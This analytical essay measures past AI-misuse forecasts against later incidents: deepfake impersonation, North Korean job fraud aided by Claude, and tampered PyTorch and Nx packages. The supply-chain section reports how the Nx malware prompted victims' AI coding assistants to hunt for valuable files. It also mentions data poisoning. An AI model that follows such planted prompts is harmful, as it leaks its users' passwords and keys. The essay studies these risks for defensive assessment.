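*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 ways criminals, terrorists or governments might misuse AI. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups discussed scenarios and defenses. On the second, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. The report did not rank the threats. It lists 36 participants, mostly from universities, research institutes and technology companies, and none from a police force, a bank or a victims' organization.

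*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not firm forecasts, and that they had certainly not foreseen every misuse people would invent.

Brundage and colleagues were better at identifying kinds of attack than at judging how soon they would come. Several of their scenarios resembled later events. In one, chatbots win a victim's trust through long conversations and might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. The report also suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their target's language. Romance scammers now use ChatGPT to translate their messages, and the thieves who robbed Arup in January 2024 faked a whole video meeting, about a year after the report's forecast window closed. In another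 scenario, a criminal group uses AI to find software flaws and spread ransomware through them. Google did not report a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably developed with AI until May 2026.

### Eighteen crimes ranked in London

University College London gathered 31 people in February 2019 to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten worked in government, defense or policing, and seven came from companies. The organizers had collected examples from research, news and fiction, and the participants could add their own.

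Groups of four to six people sorted the crimes by harm, by the criminal's gain, by how achievable they were, and by how hard they would be to stop. Each sorting grid had few places at the ends and more in the middle, so a group could not call everything severe. The organizers merged similar entries into 18 crimes and combined the scores:

severity = min(A + D, H + P)

A stands for achievability, D for the difficulty of stopping the crime, H for harm and P for the criminal's profit or other gain. The formula takes the smaller of A + D and H + P, so a crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank high. A crime that scored 2 on both A and D but −1 on both H and P would get −2.

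UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) reported that impersonation by voice or video ranked first among AI crime threats, and urged policymakers to act before new "crime harvests" arrived. The other crimes in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

| Threat | Brundage and colleagues | London workshop | Record so far |
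|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by voice or video | Listed | Ranked first | Hit |
| Tailored phishing | Listed | High | Hit on adoption; effect on losses undecided |
| AI-written fake news | Listed | High | Probably too high; no visible breakthrough for covert campaigns |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Listed | High | Too high so far; no widely reported attack |
| Automated attacks on software | Listed | Medium | Probably too low |
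| Stalking and sexual abuse | One paragraph on face-swapped videos | Stalking low; sexual images had no entry | Too low |
| Remote-job fraud | Not listed | Not listed | Miss |
| Tampered software packages | Related threats only | Related threats only | Near miss |

News coverage seems to have influenced the London ranking. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 made headlines during the workshop, and the organizers cited the story to support the high achievability score for fake news. They also acknowledged that worries about elections and disinformation had influenced the results.

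The delegates had terrorist attacks with trucks in mind when they discussed driverless vehicles. With self-driving cars, a terrorist group would not need to recruit drivers, and one person might be able to carry out several attacks. But the attacker would have to override the car's safety systems, while anyone willing to drive a truck into a crowd can rent one. The exercise rated the harm a successful attack would cause, not how much AI would add to what attackers could already do, which helps explain why the crime ranked so high despite the easier alternative. The 15-year window runs until 2034, so it is too early to call the warning a false alarm.

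Delegates expected blackmail to be highly profitable because software could search many people's data for secrets. The FBI's figures give little support to that expectation so far, since extortion complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 reported average losses of about $1,600. But the delegates also recognized that blackmail victims are often reluctant to report it.

Stalking ranked low for a different reason. Delegates accepted that it does great damage to the victim, but gave it a low harm score because each case affects one person. That score does not account for how many people might use an AI tool for stalking, each against a different victim.

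The workshop's examples of fake video were calls to elderly parents and false footage of public figures. The workshop had no category for sexual images, although face-swapped pornography had been spreading online for more than a year. Brundage and colleagues noticed these videos while writing their report, but gave them only one paragraph, in the chapter on political security, compared with about six pages on robots and drones. The paragraph treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop believing what they see, and did not mention the women whose faces appeared in them. The workshops could have foreseen this harm because it was already happening, and a victims' group could have told either of them about it.

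### Remote workers with false identities

North Korean programmers apply for remote jobs under false names and send much of their pay to their government, which is under international sanctions. Some also steal data from their employers' networks. This fraud was not on either list, nor among the seven misuses that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed.

US sanctions officials knew about the basic scheme before the London workshop. In September 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned technology companies in China and Russia over North Korean workers who disguised their identities. In May 2022, US agencies warned employers that North Korea had thousands of such workers. The following month, the FBI reported complaints about applicants for remote jobs who used stolen identities and deepfakes. In some video interviews, the applicant's lips did not match the voice. The FBI did not attribute those applications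 to North Korea, but employers had seen how AI could help someone get a job under a false name.

In June 2025, the US Justice Department said that North Korean workers in the schemes it was prosecuting had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that such workers earned $250 million to $600 million a year. These figures cover the whole fraud, much of which needed no AI, so they don't show how much AI added to the workers' earnings.

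Better evidence of AI's contribution came in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that some North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep technical jobs appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea had previously needed years to train workers for these jobs. If Anthropic was right, models had increased the number of people who could commit this fraud, though the fraud itself was old. The FBI's figures for employment fraud losses would capture little of this, because an employer who gets working software for the salary it pays may not notice the fraud.

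The London workshop arranged its sessions around what AI could do, such as make predictions, produce fake content or control vehicles. That approach works better for crimes that resemble the technology, such as impersonation, than for long-running frauds in which AI takes over a few of the tasks. The organizers could also have started with crimes that already required a lot of skilled labor and asked which parts of the work a model might do. Someone who investigated North Korea's workers could have pointed to the interviews, the English and the programming. A third of the delegates already came from the public sector, so inviting more officials might not have been enough. The organizers would have needed to ask them about frauds that didn't yet involve AI.

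### Software that companies install themselves

The software packages that programmers download often install other packages. An attacker who tampers with one package can get into many companies without breaking into each one. Companies that adopt AI depend on additional packages, and on coding assistants that can recommend packages and read a programmer's files.

Both lists included related threats but not this one. Brundage and colleagues warned that attackers could plant hidden weaknesses in a model by corrupting its training data. But their passage headed "Software supply chain" was about ready-made programs that might help someone attack with a robot, not programs that attackers might corrupt. The delegates in London thought that poisoning training data could do serious harm but would be difficult, because widely used sources are hard to change and many people check them. They also thought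 that disrupting AI systems would usually require inside knowledge or access.

An attack on PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, avoided both obstacles because the attacker did not have to change PyTorch itself or get into anyone's network beforehand. In December 2022, someone uploaded a package to Python's public library under the same name as one of PyTorch's components. For about five days, many people who installed a test version of PyTorch on Linux received the malicious package, which collected information from their computers.

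Specialists already knew the method, which the security researcher Alex Birsan had described in February 2021 after using it to run harmless code inside Apple, Microsoft and other companies. That same year, OpenAI saw Codex complete the misspelled name of a fake package. An assessor who read both findings could have predicted that AI developers' packages would become targets and that coding assistants might lead programmers to malicious packages.

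Later attackers used AI coding assistants more directly. In August 2025, someone published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool. The malware in them prompted any AI coding assistants installed on a victim's computer to search for valuable files. The attack exposed more than 2,000 passwords and access keys. There is no reliable count of such attacks, and AI's contribution varies. PyTorch was an attractive target because so many AI developers use it, but the same trick works on software unrelated to AI. Malware could also have searched the Nx victims' files without an assistant, though perhaps less effectively.

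These cases suggest that people outside an assessment often knew about the attack routes it left out. Treasury officials knew about the false workers, and security researchers knew about the packages. The assessors mostly missed the connection between a known crime and a new tool.

### The 2026 survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, which might be expected to miss less. It surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated the severity of 24 risks over five years, each rating only the risks they knew about.

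Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each averaged 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Concentration of power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44. The experts put the chance of catastrophe under current practices at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

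False information stayed near the top, as in London. The rise of competition and concentrated power may not mean that experts had changed their minds, because the older lists covered mainly deliberate attacks. Brundage and colleagues had explicitly excluded a race between developers that weakened safety. The high percentages can't be checked yet because they refer to the period until 2030. Saeri and colleagues cautioned that specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

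The 24 categories came from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. This made the survey broad, but some entries combined very different harms. "Fraud and scams" covered cheating on research, impersonation for money, and humiliating or sexual images. Child sexual abuse material was under "toxic content". Attacks on the tools programmers use were grouped with every other security weakness in AI systems. A government can't use a single severity score for such a group to decide whether to spend money on helping victims of sexual images or on stopping impostors.

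The experts' written comments were often more specific than the categories. One expert wrote that sensitive information accumulates in the plug-ins and other connections that give AI agents access to company data. Another worried about chatbots that act out illegal sexual scenarios. Comments like these could serve as early warnings, but readers who see only the averages will miss them.

The panel was also narrower than its size suggests. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant AI role or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. A detective who investigates job fraud or a counselor who supports victims of sexual extortion would not qualify through that work alone. Of the experts who gave their type of employer, about 5 percent worked for a government, compared with almost a third of the delegates in London.

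### What incident databases can add

Records of actual cases can reveal threats that no panel has imagined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Many were accidents or failures, such as self-driving car crashes, so only some help with judging misuse. An analyst could check the misuse cases for any that a threat list does not cover.

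The database could also give a rough idea of how much remains unlisted. A statistical method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind:

P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of cases and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear only once. If a database held 400 cases of misuse and 20 were the only examples of their kind, the chance would be about 5 percent. If 100 were, it would be 25 percent, and a threat list based on those cases would deserve much less trust. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the cases into kinds. It also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, so it would probably be too low just after a major new capability appeared.

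Databases can also miss a common crime for years, because they include a case only after someone has recognized and reported it. A company that unknowingly employs a North Korean programmer has nothing to report, and a victim of sexual images may not want publicity. Confidential complaints to police, banks and support groups could reveal some of these crimes earlier. The FBI based its 2022 warning about deepfaked job applicants on such complaints, three years before Anthropic described how North Korean workers were using Claude.
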